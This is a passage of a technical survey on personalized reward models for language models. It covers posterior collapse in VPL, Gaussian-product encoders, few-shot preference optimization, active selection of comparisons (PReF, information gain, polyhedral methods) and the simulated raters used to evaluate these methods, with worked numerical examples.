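An encoder can also return the same distribution for every rater, however clear their choices are. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known in variational autoencoders, the family of networks that inspired VPL. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports it in VPL.

The training objective makes collapse easy to fall into. For one latent dimension with mean μ and variance s², the KL term is

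½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The penalty is 0.82β for an estimate with mean 1 and variance 0.25, and zero for an estimate equal to the prior. An informative estimate is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the predictions. Early in training, the encoder's output is mostly noise, and the reward network can predict what most raters choose from the prompt and answer alone, so it can do well while ignoring z. Once it ignores z, describing the rater no longer improves any prediction, and even a tiny penalty pushes the encoder toward the prior. The result is a pooled reward model with an encoder that contributes nothing.

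To detect collapse, Kim and Kim counted the active latent dimensions, meaning those whose mean varies noticeably from one rater to another. In a dataset with four types of simulated rater, VPL had no active dimensions at any of three penalty strengths, with either of two language models. In a dataset with two types, it collapsed at the weakest penalty, but about 90% of the dimensions were active when the penalty was ten times as strong. So a developer can't prevent collapse just by reducing the penalty strength β.

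Active dimensions don't guarantee a useful estimate either. In the runs with about 90% of them active, VPL's accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the pooled model's. The encoder's output differed between sets of comparisons, but the differences didn't help predict choices.

Kim and Kim based their remedy on an experiment with fictitious raters. They created each one by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in all of a rater's comparisons, then gave the swapped comparisons to the encoder. A collapsed encoder returned the same mean and variance as it did for the original comparisons. On a simple dataset where VPL worked, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed the same.

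Weights fitted with a ridge penalty have this mirror property automatically, whereas an encoder has to learn it from data. Swapping every choice turns each d into −d, so the best weights change from w to −w. The Hessian stays the same because it depends on the data only through p(1 − p) and products of d with itself, so the estimate is equally precise for both raters.

Swap-guided preference learning adds it to the training loss as

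½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

where μ and ℓ are the encoder's mean and log-variance for the real rater, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the fictitious one, cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and η balances the two parts. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same direction. A collapsed encoder can't achieve this, because it gives both raters the same mean.

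The method also changes the network in two ways. The first change passes z through a series of transformations that can give its distribution a more complicated shape than a bell curve. Kim and Kim split the information that controls these transformations into two parts. The part that reverses when the choices are swapped only shifts z, and the part that doesn't reverse only rescales it. The second change lets z influence the reward more when it carries a strong signal about the rater. Together, the three changes prevented collapse in every setting Kim and Kim tested and added less than 2% to the training time. Accuracy rose by about five points with four types of rater but only by about one point with two.

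The mirror condition makes most sense for tastes on which people disagree. An invented rater who reverses all of a real rater's choices also prefers the less accurate and less coherent answers, which hardly anyone does.

Kim and Kim found almost no gain from VPL over a pooled model, whereas Poddar and colleagues originally reported gains of about 25 points with two types of rater and 8 with four. The data may explain part of the difference. Poddar and colleagues removed comparisons on which all types agreed, and their pooled model's accuracy was close to chance. Kim and Kim's pooled model predicted 62% and 57% of choices on datasets with the same names, which suggests that their versions contained more agreement between types. The two teams also used different language models. The conflicting results show that VPL's success depends heavily on the setup.

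### Multiplying Gaussians

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* uses an encoder to produce ordinary reward weights. Its method, VRF, has three stages.

First, each comparison becomes a normal (Gaussian) distribution. A language model represents the chosen and rejected answers as vectors, and a small network takes their average and difference and returns a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ in each of 64 dimensions. The mean is an estimate, from that comparison alone, of where the rater lies in a shared space of tastes, and σᵢ is how uncertain that estimate is.

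Second, VRF multiplies these Gaussians. The product is another Gaussian, after rescaling, with

μ = Σᵢ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σᵢ(1/σᵢ²) and σ² = 1 / Σᵢ(1/σᵢ²)

in each dimension. Suppose there is only one dimension, and a rater's first comparison gives a mean of 1 with variance 0.25, while the second gives −1 with variance 1. Their precisions, which are one divided by the variance, are 4 and 1. The product has mean (4 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/5 = 0.6 and variance 1/5 = 0.2. The first comparison counts four times as much as the second because it is four times as precise. A plain average of the means would be 0.

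Third, VRF measures the distance between the rater's Gaussian and K others, the bases, which it learns in training. Each basis belongs to one reward component. The squared distance adds the squared differences between the means and between the standard deviations, averaged over dimensions. A softmax turns these distances into weights:

wₖ = exp(−distanceₖ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−distanceⱼ²/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the nearest basis dominates. Suppose there are two bases with equal standard deviations and with means at 1 and −1. The standard deviations then cancel out, and the squared distances from 0.6 are effectively 0.16 and 2.56. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.92 and 0.08. The plain average of 0 would have given 0.5 and 0.5. Like LoRe's, these weights are positive and sum to one, so VRF also can't represent a rater whose taste is more extreme than every component.

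The product formula gives the same variance whether or not the comparisons agree. If two comparisons each have variance 1, the product has variance 0.5 whether their means are 1 and 1 or 5 and −5. A true posterior would take contradictions into account, but with this formula, a rater whose choices contradict each other gets a wider Gaussian only if the individual comparisons have larger variances.

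VRF also changes the training loss so that a predicted gap has less effect when the component gaps differ more. It models the gap as random, with mean w·d and variance equal to the w-weighted spread of the component gaps around that mean. For weights (0.5, 0.5) and difference vector (2, −1), the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 2.25, which lowers the predicted probability of the choice from 62% to 59%. But the variance depends on w and not on how well the comparisons determine w, so a rater known to value two components equally gets the same prediction as one whose equal weights are a guess.

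The researchers removed parts of VRF one at a time to see which matter. Replacing the product of Gaussians with a plain average reduced accuracy for unseen raters by 0.1 to 1.0 points across three datasets. VRF's prior is an even mixture of the K bases, so an estimate near any of them incurs only a small penalty. Replacing this prior with VPL's standard normal distribution reduced accuracy more, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what VRF learns about the population, and less from how it weighs one rater's comparisons.

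### What the speed is worth

The VRF paper reports that VRF estimates one rater's weights in 0.6 milliseconds and VPL in 0.2 milliseconds, while PAL, LoRe and PReF, which fit the weights by optimization, take 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million raters, VRF would take ten minutes and PReF more than 30 hours. These figures exclude the time a language model needs to process the rater's comparisons, which the paper reports separately.

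A new rater wouldn't notice a tenth of a second after spending several minutes on comparisons. The difference matters only to a service that often re-estimates weights for millions of people. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of optimizer. With ten comparisons and 12 components, one step of Newton's method takes a few thousand multiplications, and our earlier example was nearly solved after one step. A careful implementation should take far less than 83 milliseconds, so speed is a weak reason to prefer an encoder to fitted weights. Better estimates from very few comparisons would be a stronger reason.

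### Putting the comparisons in the prompt

A language model can also adapt in context. The developer puts the rater's comparisons into the model's input as examples and leaves its parameters unchanged. The estimate of the rater then exists only in the model's internal activity, so there are no reward weights to inspect or store. Each time the model answers, it has to process the comparisons again or reuse saved results from processing them earlier.

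An early method, group preference optimization, trains a model to predict a group's answers to survey questions from a few of the group's other answers. Poddar and colleagues point out that it works with fixed answer options and doesn't learn a reward for long texts.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to open-ended answers in *FSPO*, short for few-shot preference optimization. Each training step picks a rater, puts a few of that rater's comparisons in the prompt, and trains the model on another of their comparisons. This is meta-learning across raters, but unlike MAML it requires no gradient step for a new rater.

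FSPO has no separate reward model. If π is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer and π₀ is the probability before this training, the answer's reward is β log(π/π₀). An answer has a high reward if training made it more probable for this rater. Let h be the log-ratio log(π/π₀) of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. One of the losses that Singh and colleagues use is

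(h − 1/(2β))²

The loss is smallest when the reward gap βh is one half. Because this target is finite, separated data don't make the weights grow without bound, as they would under the logistic loss.

Singh and colleagues also describe a rater's N choices as N bits of information, which can distinguish at most 2^N people. Five choices can therefore separate at most 32 kinds of rater, and ten at most 1,024. This limit applies to every method in this report, and a method can get around it only by using prior information about which kinds are common.

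In an optional step, the model writes a description of the person, such as "family-oriented and loves to travel", and then uses it when answering. Singh and colleagues train this step by rewarding descriptions that are close to the true one. The description plays a role similar to that of the weights, but the rater could also read and correct it.

True descriptions exist because the training raters are synthetic. An earlier version of the paper, *FSPO* (2025), explains that no large, high-quality dataset of real people's preferences was openly available, so the researchers used language models to produce more than a million comparisons. They generated several viewpoints on each question and wrote an answer from each one, so that the answers would differ in substance. When a synthetic person's description was too vague to settle a choice, they added details to keep later choices consistent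 with earlier ones. They found diversity and consistency crucial for transfer to real people.

A judge preferred the model's answers for synthetic raters to unpersonalized answers 87% of the time on average. In a controlled study with real people answering open-ended questions, the win rate was 70%. This is good evidence that training on synthetic raters can carry over to humans, though with a smaller effect. It doesn't show how well the model predicts a person's choices, because a win rate depends on the quality of the answers as well as on the estimate of the rater.

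Models without such training have done worse. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten comparisons by a simulated rater and asked them to predict the rater's choice in another. Both performed at chance, while the reward-feature model was correct about 70% of the time.

This test was unusually hard for a language model. Each simulated rater liked or disliked 13 properties of the text, including the share of letters that are vowels and the amount of alliteration. Knowing what people tend to want doesn't help predict such tastes. Ten choices are also too few to identify which of the 8,192 possible combinations of likes and dislikes a rater has. The reward-feature model had learned which properties matter from the choices of 60 other simulated raters, but the language models had only the ten comparisons. Both language models date from 2024 and are several generations old. The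 result is therefore weak evidence about what current models can do, especially with ordinary human tastes.

People can also describe their own preferences. PRISM's participants wrote instructions for how a model should respond to them, and Shenfeld and colleagues put these into the prompt. A simulated judge preferred the resulting answers to unpersonalized ones 62% of the time. PReF, using five comparisons instead of the instructions, reached 77%. Comparisons seem to contain information that people's own instructions leave out, although PReF may have had an advantage because its components had also been trained on simulated choices.

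### Do encoders stop improving?

The main objection to amortized inference is that it may waste later comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues compared VPL with PReF on their dataset of simulated raters with two traits each:

| Comparisons from the new rater | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 1.6 to 1.8 points either way, so the methods are indistinguishable at five comparisons and PReF is clearly ahead at 20. VPL may have gained about a point between 10 and 20 comparisons. The caption calls these figures win rates, while the text describes them as a measure of how well the reward predicts choices. PReF has the advantage on either reading. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that in-context learning has difficulty using many examples.

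Fitted weights are statistically consistent, meaning they converge to the rater's true weights as comparisons accumulate, provided that the components cover the rater's taste and the comparisons test every direction. An encoder's estimates also converge, but to whatever weights its training makes it return for a very large set of comparisons, and these may not be the rater's true weights.

We can see this with an encoder that averages a rater's difference vectors. Suppose the rater has weights (1, 1), and answers differ more in thoroughness than in friendliness, with variances of 4 and 1. If the differences follow bell curves, the average converges to the direction (4, 1), which is 14° from the thoroughness axis, while the true weights are at 45°. Training can correct this by teaching the encoder to divide the two entries by 4 and 1. But if a new rater gets comparisons in which both qualities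 vary equally, the same correction moves the estimate to 76°. It stays there after a thousand comparisons and ranks about 17% of such pairs incorrectly. Logistic regression converges to 45° in both cases. A developer who selects comparisons rather than drawing them at random changes their distribution in this way.

Averaging also discards the number of comparisons. The attention weights in a self-attention layer sum to one, so presenting every comparison twice leaves the layer's averages unchanged. When the rater in the earlier example repeated the same four choices, the ridge estimate grew, but an average would stay the same. VRF's product does reflect the number of comparisons, since its variance shrinks with each one, but its mean is still a weighted average and can converge to the wrong value.

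The training data add to the problem. In the UltraFeedback experiments, Poddar and colleagues trained their encoder on sets of at most eight comparisons, far fewer than 20. The encoder also has only a limited number of raters from which to learn how tastes relate to choices. If those raters fall into a few types, it can predict their choices by recognizing the type, and training won't push it to learn the finer distinctions that a twentieth comparison could reveal.

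Other results are more favourable to encoders. Poddar and colleagues found that VPL became more accurate as it received more comparisons, even when some choices were wrong. On PRISM, VRF's lead over the best competing method was largest with a single comparison, at 1.9 points, which is consistent with the idea that encoders help most when there are few comparisons. But on a dataset of human judgments of summaries, where unseen raters supplied 50 comparisons each, VRF still beat LoRe, 62.4% to 61.0%. That test had only 20 unseen raters, and the two methods learned different components, so the difference may not come from how they infer the weights.

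A fair test would keep the components fixed and compare the weights an encoder infers with the weights fitted for the same raters, using from one to 50 comparisons per rater. Until someone runs that test, saturation remains a well-founded concern, but the one clear demonstration of it used simulated raters.

A developer can also combine the two approaches. VRF's output is an ordinary weight vector, so it can serve as the centre of a prior. The encoder could estimate that centre from the first five comparisons, and logistic regression could then update the estimate using only the later ones, so that no choice is counted twice.

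## Which comparisons should the new rater be shown?

The developer can also save the new rater work before estimating anything, by choosing which pairs of answers to show. Comparisons differ greatly in how much they reveal, and the Hessian measures by how much. One comparison adds

p(1 − p)(v·d)²

to the curvature of the loss along a direction v of length one, and so makes the estimate of w more precise in that direction.

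Suppose a rater has weights (1, 1) on thoroughness and friendliness. The pairs with difference vectors (0.1, −0.1) and (2, −2) are both ties for this rater (p = 0.5), the first because its answers are nearly the same and the second because two large advantages cancel out. But the second pair provides 400 times as much information about the balance between the two weights, because its answers differ 20 times as much.

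Estimating the length of w calls for a different kind of pair, in which one answer is moderately better on both counts. The choice provides little information about length if the advantage is so small that the rater chooses almost at random, or so large that the rater almost always picks the better answer. This information is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared reward gap. It is highest when the gap is about 2.4, where the rater picks the better answer 92% of the time.

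### Market research: cutting the set of possible weights

Market researchers worked on this problem long before reward models existed. In conjoint analysis, people choose between descriptions of products, such as cameras with different prices and features, and the researcher infers how much weight each person gives each feature. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) uses each person's earlier answers to design their next question.

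Their method tracks all the weights consistent with the rater's choices so far. These form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and each new choice cuts off part of it. The best cut goes through the centre, so that either choice is about equally likely, and runs perpendicular to the region's longest axis, the direction in which the weights are least certain. A cut along that axis would also halve the region, but it would leave a long, thin piece.

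The method requires non-negative weights with a fixed sum. If the sum is one, our rater's choices (2, −1) and (−1, 2) mean that the weight of thoroughness is between 1/3 and 2/3. The best next comparison splits this range at 1/2 and has difference vector (1, −1). The method would never show a pair like (1, 1), because with non-negative weights every rater prefers the answer that is better in both respects.

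In simulations, these questions worked well in many settings, particularly when people's tastes varied widely and their choices were reliable.

### Robotics: volume removal and information gain

Robotics researchers use the same linear reward, with features of a robot's movements as the components. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program generate pairs of movements and ask a person which was better. Their rule, volume removal, selects the pair whose answer is expected to rule out the largest share of the remaining possible weights. In a driving simulation, this rule found the desired reward faster than choosing questions without regard to how informative they would be.

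For a pair of options, let P be the probability of choosing the first one, averaged over all weights that are still plausible. Volume removal then maximizes

1 − P² − (1 − P)²

which is highest when P is one half. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that this has an absurd consequence. Two identical options always have P = 0.5, so they achieve the best possible score, although the answer reveals nothing. The rule works in practice only because optimizers usually get stuck at some other pair before they find this solution.

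Their alternative is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about w, measured in bits. It can be written as

h(P) − average of h(p)

where p is the probability of choosing the first option under one particular set of weights, the average is over plausible weights, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a choice with probability p. The first term is high when the developer can't predict the choice. The second is high when the rater would be unsure even with known weights, so subtracting it favours questions that people find easy.

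Suppose half of the plausible sets of weights make the rater certain to choose the first option, and the other half make the rater certain to choose the second. Then P is 0.5 and the answer provides one bit of information about the weights. If every plausible set of weights makes the choice a coin toss, P is also 0.5, but the answer provides no information about them. This is the earlier distinction between firm camps and torn raters, applied to the possible tastes of one person.

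Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules, information gain and volume removal, on four simulated tasks. Simulated people who had to pick one of the options gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers per run with information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. Learning the reward was also faster with information gain.

### PReF's rule

Shenfeld and colleagues brought active query selection to personalized reward models with their method, PReF. It starts with a random pair. After each of the rater's choices, it fits the weights with a ridge penalty and looks for the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain.

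To measure this uncertainty, PReF needs a confidence set, a region that contains the rater's true weights with high probability. Let ŵ be the current estimate and H the Hessian at ŵ, including the penalty. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around ŵ:

(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) ≤ ζ²

where ζ sets its size. The ellipsoid is short in directions with high curvature and long in directions the comparisons have hardly tested.

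The uncertainty of a candidate pair is the largest error in its predicted gap that the confidence set allows, which is the maximum of |w·d − ŵ·d| over the ellipsoid. To find it, write z = H^(1/2)(w − ŵ), which turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius ζ. The error becomes the inner product of z with H^(−1/2)d, and is largest when the two are parallel:

uncertainty = ζ √(dᵀH⁻¹d)

Among difference vectors of equal length, this is highest for the one along the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the longest axis of the ellipsoid. The polyhedral method is similar but uses a polyhedron instead of an ellipsoid.

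If ν is this eigenvector, PReF then has to find two answers whose component scores differ by ν. Shenfeld and colleagues propose generating them with a method that steers a language model while it writes, aiming for component scores of ν/2 in one answer and −ν/2 in the other. A developer could instead calculate the uncertainty of many existing pairs and show the rater the most uncertain one.

With simulated raters, 15 comparisons chosen in this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Random pairs are inefficient because they mostly provide information about the qualities that differ most between answers. If answers typically differ four times as much in thoroughness as in friendliness, a random comparison provides about 16 times as much information about the weight of thoroughness as about the weight of friendliness, so the estimate for friendliness improves more slowly.

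The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. The tightest known confidence set uses a different Hessian for every candidate w, which makes the search impractical. Using only the Hessian at ŵ makes the search easy, but the guarantee then requires enlarging the set by a factor that is exponential in the number of components. For six components, e⁶ is about 400. The enlargement doesn't affect which pair PReF selects, because ζ multiplies the uncertainty of every pair equally. But it makes the set too large for a developer to use as a realistic margin of error for a rater's weights.

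### When the rule measures the wrong thing

We can now select a fourth comparison for our rater, whose first three choices were (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). With a ridge penalty of 1, the estimate is (0.59, 0.59). The first and third choices have a reward gap of 0.59, so p(1 − p) is 0.229. The second has a gap of 1.18, so p(1 − p) is 0.180. Adding the penalty gives

H ≈ [[2.33, −0.74], [−0.74, 2.33]]

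The curvature is 1.59 along (1, 1) and 3.06 along (1, −1). Both difference vectors have a squared length of 2, so the squared uncertainty, leaving out ζ, is 2/1.59 ≈ 1.26 for (1, 1) and 2/3.06 ≈ 0.65 for (1, −1). PReF therefore shows the rater the (1, 1) pair, in which one answer is better on both dimensions.

The next table compares the rules on four candidate pairs. For volume removal and information gain, it uses a normal distribution over the plausible weights, centred on the estimate, with covariance matrix H⁻¹.

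| Difference vector | PReF: squared uncertainty | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), identical scores | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| (1, 1) | 1.26 | 0.40 | 0.13 bits |
| (1, −1) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 bits |
| (2, −2) | 2.61 | 0.50 | 0.26 bits |

Information gain also ranks (1, 1) above (1, −1). Volume removal ranks (1, −1) higher, but it gives a pair of identical answers the same score. The bottom row shows that the size of the difference between two answers can matter more than its direction, so it helps to look for answers that differ a lot.

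PReF's preference for (1, 1) over (1, −1) is reasonable if the aim is to know w precisely. But along the diagonal, the uncertainty is about the length of w, which doesn't affect how w ranks answers. We can see this by fitting the weights again after each possible choice:

| Fourth pair shown | Rater's choice | New estimate | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | The better answer | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° |
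| (1, 1) | The worse answer | (0.22, 0.22) | 45° |
| (1, −1) | The more thorough answer | (0.74, 0.45) | 32° |
| (1, −1) | The friendlier answer | (0.45, 0.74) | 58° |

If we show the first pair, the angle stays at 45° whatever the rater chooses, so none of the predictions about which answer they will prefer change. If we show the second pair, the angle changes by about 13°, which reverses about 7% of the predictions if difference vectors point equally often in all directions.

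The rule can also repeat the mistake. If our rater always picks the better answer and these are the only two kinds of pair available, PReF shows eight pairs like (1, 1) before it shows one like (1, −1). Each choice makes w longer, which makes similar choices more predictable and so less informative. The curvature along the diagonal therefore rises slowly, so that direction stays the most uncertain.

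PReF's score omits the factor p(1 − p) for the candidate pair, so it ignores how little a predictable choice would reveal. The score for (4, 4) is 16 times the score for (1, 1), although the estimate already gives a 99% chance that the rater will choose the better answer in (4, 4). Multiplying the squared uncertainty by p(1 − p) gives 0.17 for (4, 4) and 0.23 for (1, 1), which reverses the ranking. A developer who selects from ready-made pairs should therefore include the factor.

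The example exaggerates the problem because length accounts for one of its two directions. With eight components, it would account for one of eight, and most of PReF's questions could still improve rankings. Length is also worth estimating because it affects how strongly the reward steers a language model. But if the aim is to rank answers, a simple correction would be to ignore uncertainty along ŵ and select the pair with the most uncertainty in the remaining directions. In our example, this selects (1, −1).

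A more general solution is to choose comparisons by regret, which *APReL* (2021), a paper on a software library for active preference learning, attributes to Wilde, Kulić and Smith. This approach aims to find the best behaviour instead of the exact weights. For language models, the developer would take two plausible weight vectors, find the best answer under each, and calculate how much reward a rater with one set of weights would lose by getting the other's answer. The weights (0.2, 0.2) and (3, 3) have the same best answer, so the loss is zero and there is no reason to ask which is right. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites evidence that selecting questions by uncertainty about the parameters can be suboptimal.

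### Asking about criteria

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) ask people directly about their preferences instead of showing them pairs of answers. Their method, CAPE (called Pep in its first version), asks how much someone wants a quality such as humour or formal definitions, and the person replies on a scale from 1 to 5 or expresses no preference.

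CAPE first learns offline, from complete preference profiles, which preferences tend to occur together, for example that people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. Online, it uses Bayes' rule to update its prediction of the whole profile after each reply. It then asks about the criterion with the most uncertain prediction, or the one that should reveal most about the others. After five questions, a language model receives the predicted profile, including criteria that were never asked about, and writes the response.

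The tests used simulated people, with problems in medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning. Each problem had 15 possible criteria, of which a person typically cared about two to four. CAPE averaged 80.8% on a scale where 0% means the answer suited the person no better than an unpersonalized one, and 100% means it was as good as an answer based on the person's complete profile.

A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask the questions averaged 68.5%. It had eight billion parameters, compared with about 12,000 in CAPE. But it received only one reward, at the end of each conversation, so there was no signal for which questions had been useful. There are 360,360 ways to choose five of the 15 criteria and ask about them in order, so finding a good strategy by trial and error is difficult.

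The trained model tended to use a fixed list of questions. When two people gave different answers to the same question, their next questions differed in at most 28% of cases, compared with 39–62% for CAPE. On the mathematics problems, everyone got the same questions. In one medical example, eight people got the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about.

However, CAPE would get most of its score without asking any questions. Assuming that everyone has the average preferences scored 75.5% on average, which is better than reinforcement learning and only about five points below CAPE. Choosing the questions adaptively also added little. With random questions but the same learned correlations, CAPE needed six questions to do as well as with five adaptive ones. Without the correlations, it scored close to the population average baseline however many questions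 it asked.

This agrees with the earlier result on credit cards, where the covariance of tastes accounted for most of the population prior's advantage after 11 choices. A developer using comparisons can use the same information by replacing the ridge penalty with a prior that has the training raters' covariance. H then includes the inverse of that covariance, so PReF's rule would avoid selecting comparisons to measure a component whose weight the rater's other choices already imply.

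An advantage of CAPE's questions is that each reply concerns a single, named quality. But they require people to know and report what they want, which the simulated people did without mistakes. The method also can't ask about learned components that have no names.

### One questionnaire for everyone

The opposite approach is to show every new rater the same questions. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is more practical because nobody has to generate new answers for each person. Its questionnaires have fewer than 100 questions, and the person picks one of several prepared answers to each.

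A language model reads the questionnaire and proposes 20 features on which the answers differ, such as humour or technical detail. A smaller model scores every answer on each feature, and a convex fit like the one for pairs estimates the 20 weights from the person's choices. The developer can score the prepared answers once and reuse the scores for everyone. Fitting the weights of eight people took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor.

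Thonet and colleagues tested FaST on two datasets. DnD has ten fantasy characters who choose among three actions, and ELIP has eight simulated people who choose among four explanations.

| | DnD | ELIP |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used for fitting | 64 | 50 |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Separate fine-tuned reward model for each person | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| FaST | 69.4% | 75.3% |

On ELIP, FaST was about as accurate with only 16 questions. Each choice among four answers shows that the person prefers one answer to three others, so 16 choices provide 48 inequalities, although these aren't independent. Real people may need more questions, because the profiles in ELIP combine just three either-or tastes, such as concise or detailed, and GPT-4o made all the choices.

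A developer can choose the pairs for a fixed questionnaire deliberately rather than at random. Before a rater has made any choices, a ridge estimate gives each option in every comparison a probability of one half, so the developer can calculate which set of pairs would cover all directions well. If answers from earlier raters are available, the developer can base the calculation on those raters' average weights instead. Conjoint researchers call this aggregate customization.

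A well-designed fixed questionnaire might achieve much of PReF's gain. In PReF, the rater's earlier choices affect the next question only through the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the rater prefers one response to the other. This factor is 0.25 at a reward gap of 0, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.10 at a gap of 2, so PReF selects similar pairs for everyone as long as the predicted gaps are small. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with random pairs, so their result doesn't separate the benefit of adapting to the person from the benefit of covering all directions evenly. Comparing PReF with a well-designed fixed questionnaire would separate the two.

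A shared questionnaire also helps with learning the components, because PReF initialises them with an SVD, which requires many people to judge the same pairs. But the fixed pairs limit what the developer can learn. If the prepared answers don't differ in humour, the developer can't tell from anyone's choices whether they like it.

### Near-ties, mistakes and fatigue

A question can be informative in theory but too hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues compared questions chosen by volume removal and by information gain, with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot. Everyone answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had chosen each question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the information-gain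 options apart, and they preferred the behaviour that resulted from information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) again found that volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't distinguish, while information gain avoided them.

Another remedy for near-ties is an "About Equal" button. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person notices. Let r and s be the rewards of the two options. The probabilities become

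- first option: σ(r − s − δ)
- second option: σ(s − r − δ)
- about equal: (e^(2δ) − 1) σ(r − s − δ) σ(s − r − δ)

When δ = 1, a person presses the button 46% of the time if the rewards are equal and 10% of the time if they differ by 3, so a press suggests that the reward gap is small. In the simulations with information gain, the button reduced wrong answers from 2.8–3.5 to 1.1–1.7 per run. Learning improved even when the program didn't know δ.

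Mistaken choices do the most harm to methods that treat every choice as certain. Suppose a rater gives thoroughness 45% of the total weight but accidentally picks the more thorough answer in a (1, −1) pair. The polyhedral method then permanently rules out every thoroughness weight below 50%, including the true one. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, report that the original method improved accuracy when people made few errors but not when they made many. Their new version assumes that people choose their preferred option only with some probability, so it never rules out the weights on the other side. In simulations, this helped where the original method had been weak. Logistic regression has the same protection, because any choice is possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

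Even an easy question takes time, and people may give up, as some MovieLens users did when they had to rate 15 films. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when the result is negative for every remaining question. They prove that this is the right time to stop, because a question can't be expected to become more informative after further answers. If the penalty is 0.2 bits per question, our rater should still see the pair (2, −2), which provides 0.26 bits. If only (1, 1) and (1, −1) are available, we should stop after the first three choices.

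It is hard to decide how much to penalise a question for the effort it takes to answer. Bıyık and colleagues chose a formula that favours questions about one main feature and tuned it on simulated people, who don't get tired. A developer could instead measure how many people abandon the questionnaire after each question, and how often they change their answer when a pair appears a second time.

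## How accurate are the estimates for simulated raters?

Most tests of these methods use simulated raters, which are programs that choose between answers by a known rule. Asking real people again after every change to a method would be slow and expensive. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated raters partly because most public datasets lack the overlap between raters that PReF needs. A simulated rater can judge newly written text, so a researcher can check whether an answer picked for that rater suits its tastes.

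### How researchers build a rater

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) build simulated raters from existing reward models in *PersonalLLM*. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, obtained eight answers to each from leading language models of 2024, and scored every answer with ten public reward models. A simulated rater is a set of ten non-negative weights that sum to one, and the rater's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores. The weights are drawn from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. When α is small, nearly all of a rater's weight falls on a single reward model.

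Researchers call the setting with α = 0.001 "very diverse", which is misleading because a typical rater in it puts almost all the weight on one of the ten reward models. The sum of a rater's squared weights is 1 if one model has all the weight and 0.1 if all ten share it equally. Its average is (1 + α)/(1 + 10α), which is 0.99 at α = 0.001 and 0.55 at α = 0.1. A thousand "very diverse" raters are therefore practically ten raters, each copied about a hundred times. If the training raters come from the same distribution, a method can do well on unseen raters just by matching each one to one of these ten types.

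Zollo and colleagues compared their raters, which are mixtures of reward models, with a popular alternative in which a model judges answers as a persona, a described person. With 1,000 personas, one answer won a majority of the votes on close to 90% of prompts. With the mixtures, one answer won a majority on only about half. They also gave their simulated population opinion-survey questions, and its answers matched the spread of opinion in the United States better than those of any language model in the study that supplied the questions. This is evidence about the population as a whole, not about any single rater. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their raters closely resemble people.

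The simulated raters used by Barreto and colleagues, with their 13 likes and dislikes, follow a simpler rule. A program measures each property of an answer. The rater adds the measurements of the properties it likes, subtracts those of the properties it dislikes, and always picks the answer with the higher total.

Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play the raters. In their Attributes dataset, each rater's two traits come from seven pairs of opposites, such as verbose or concise. This makes 84 possible raters, all of whom judged the same 100 pairs of answers. The unseen raters had combinations of traits missing from the training data, but each trait would usually have appeared in some of the training raters.

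For their version of PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4o a real participant's profile, including age, values and wishes for how a model should behave, and had it pick the answer that person would probably prefer. Zollo and colleagues found that personas tend to agree with each other. To counter this, Shenfeld and colleagues kept only controversial prompts, 2,262 in all. They also had a language model rewrite one answer in each pair to suit a randomly chosen participant. This produced about 110,000 simulated choices, none of them made by the participants themselves.

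### Thirteen likes and dislikes

In their standard setting, Barreto and colleagues trained the reward-feature model on 192,000 choices from 60 raters, about 3,200 per rater, and then tested it on 500 other raters. The next table gives the 32-component model's accuracy for unseen raters.

| Comparisons from the new rater | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
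| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

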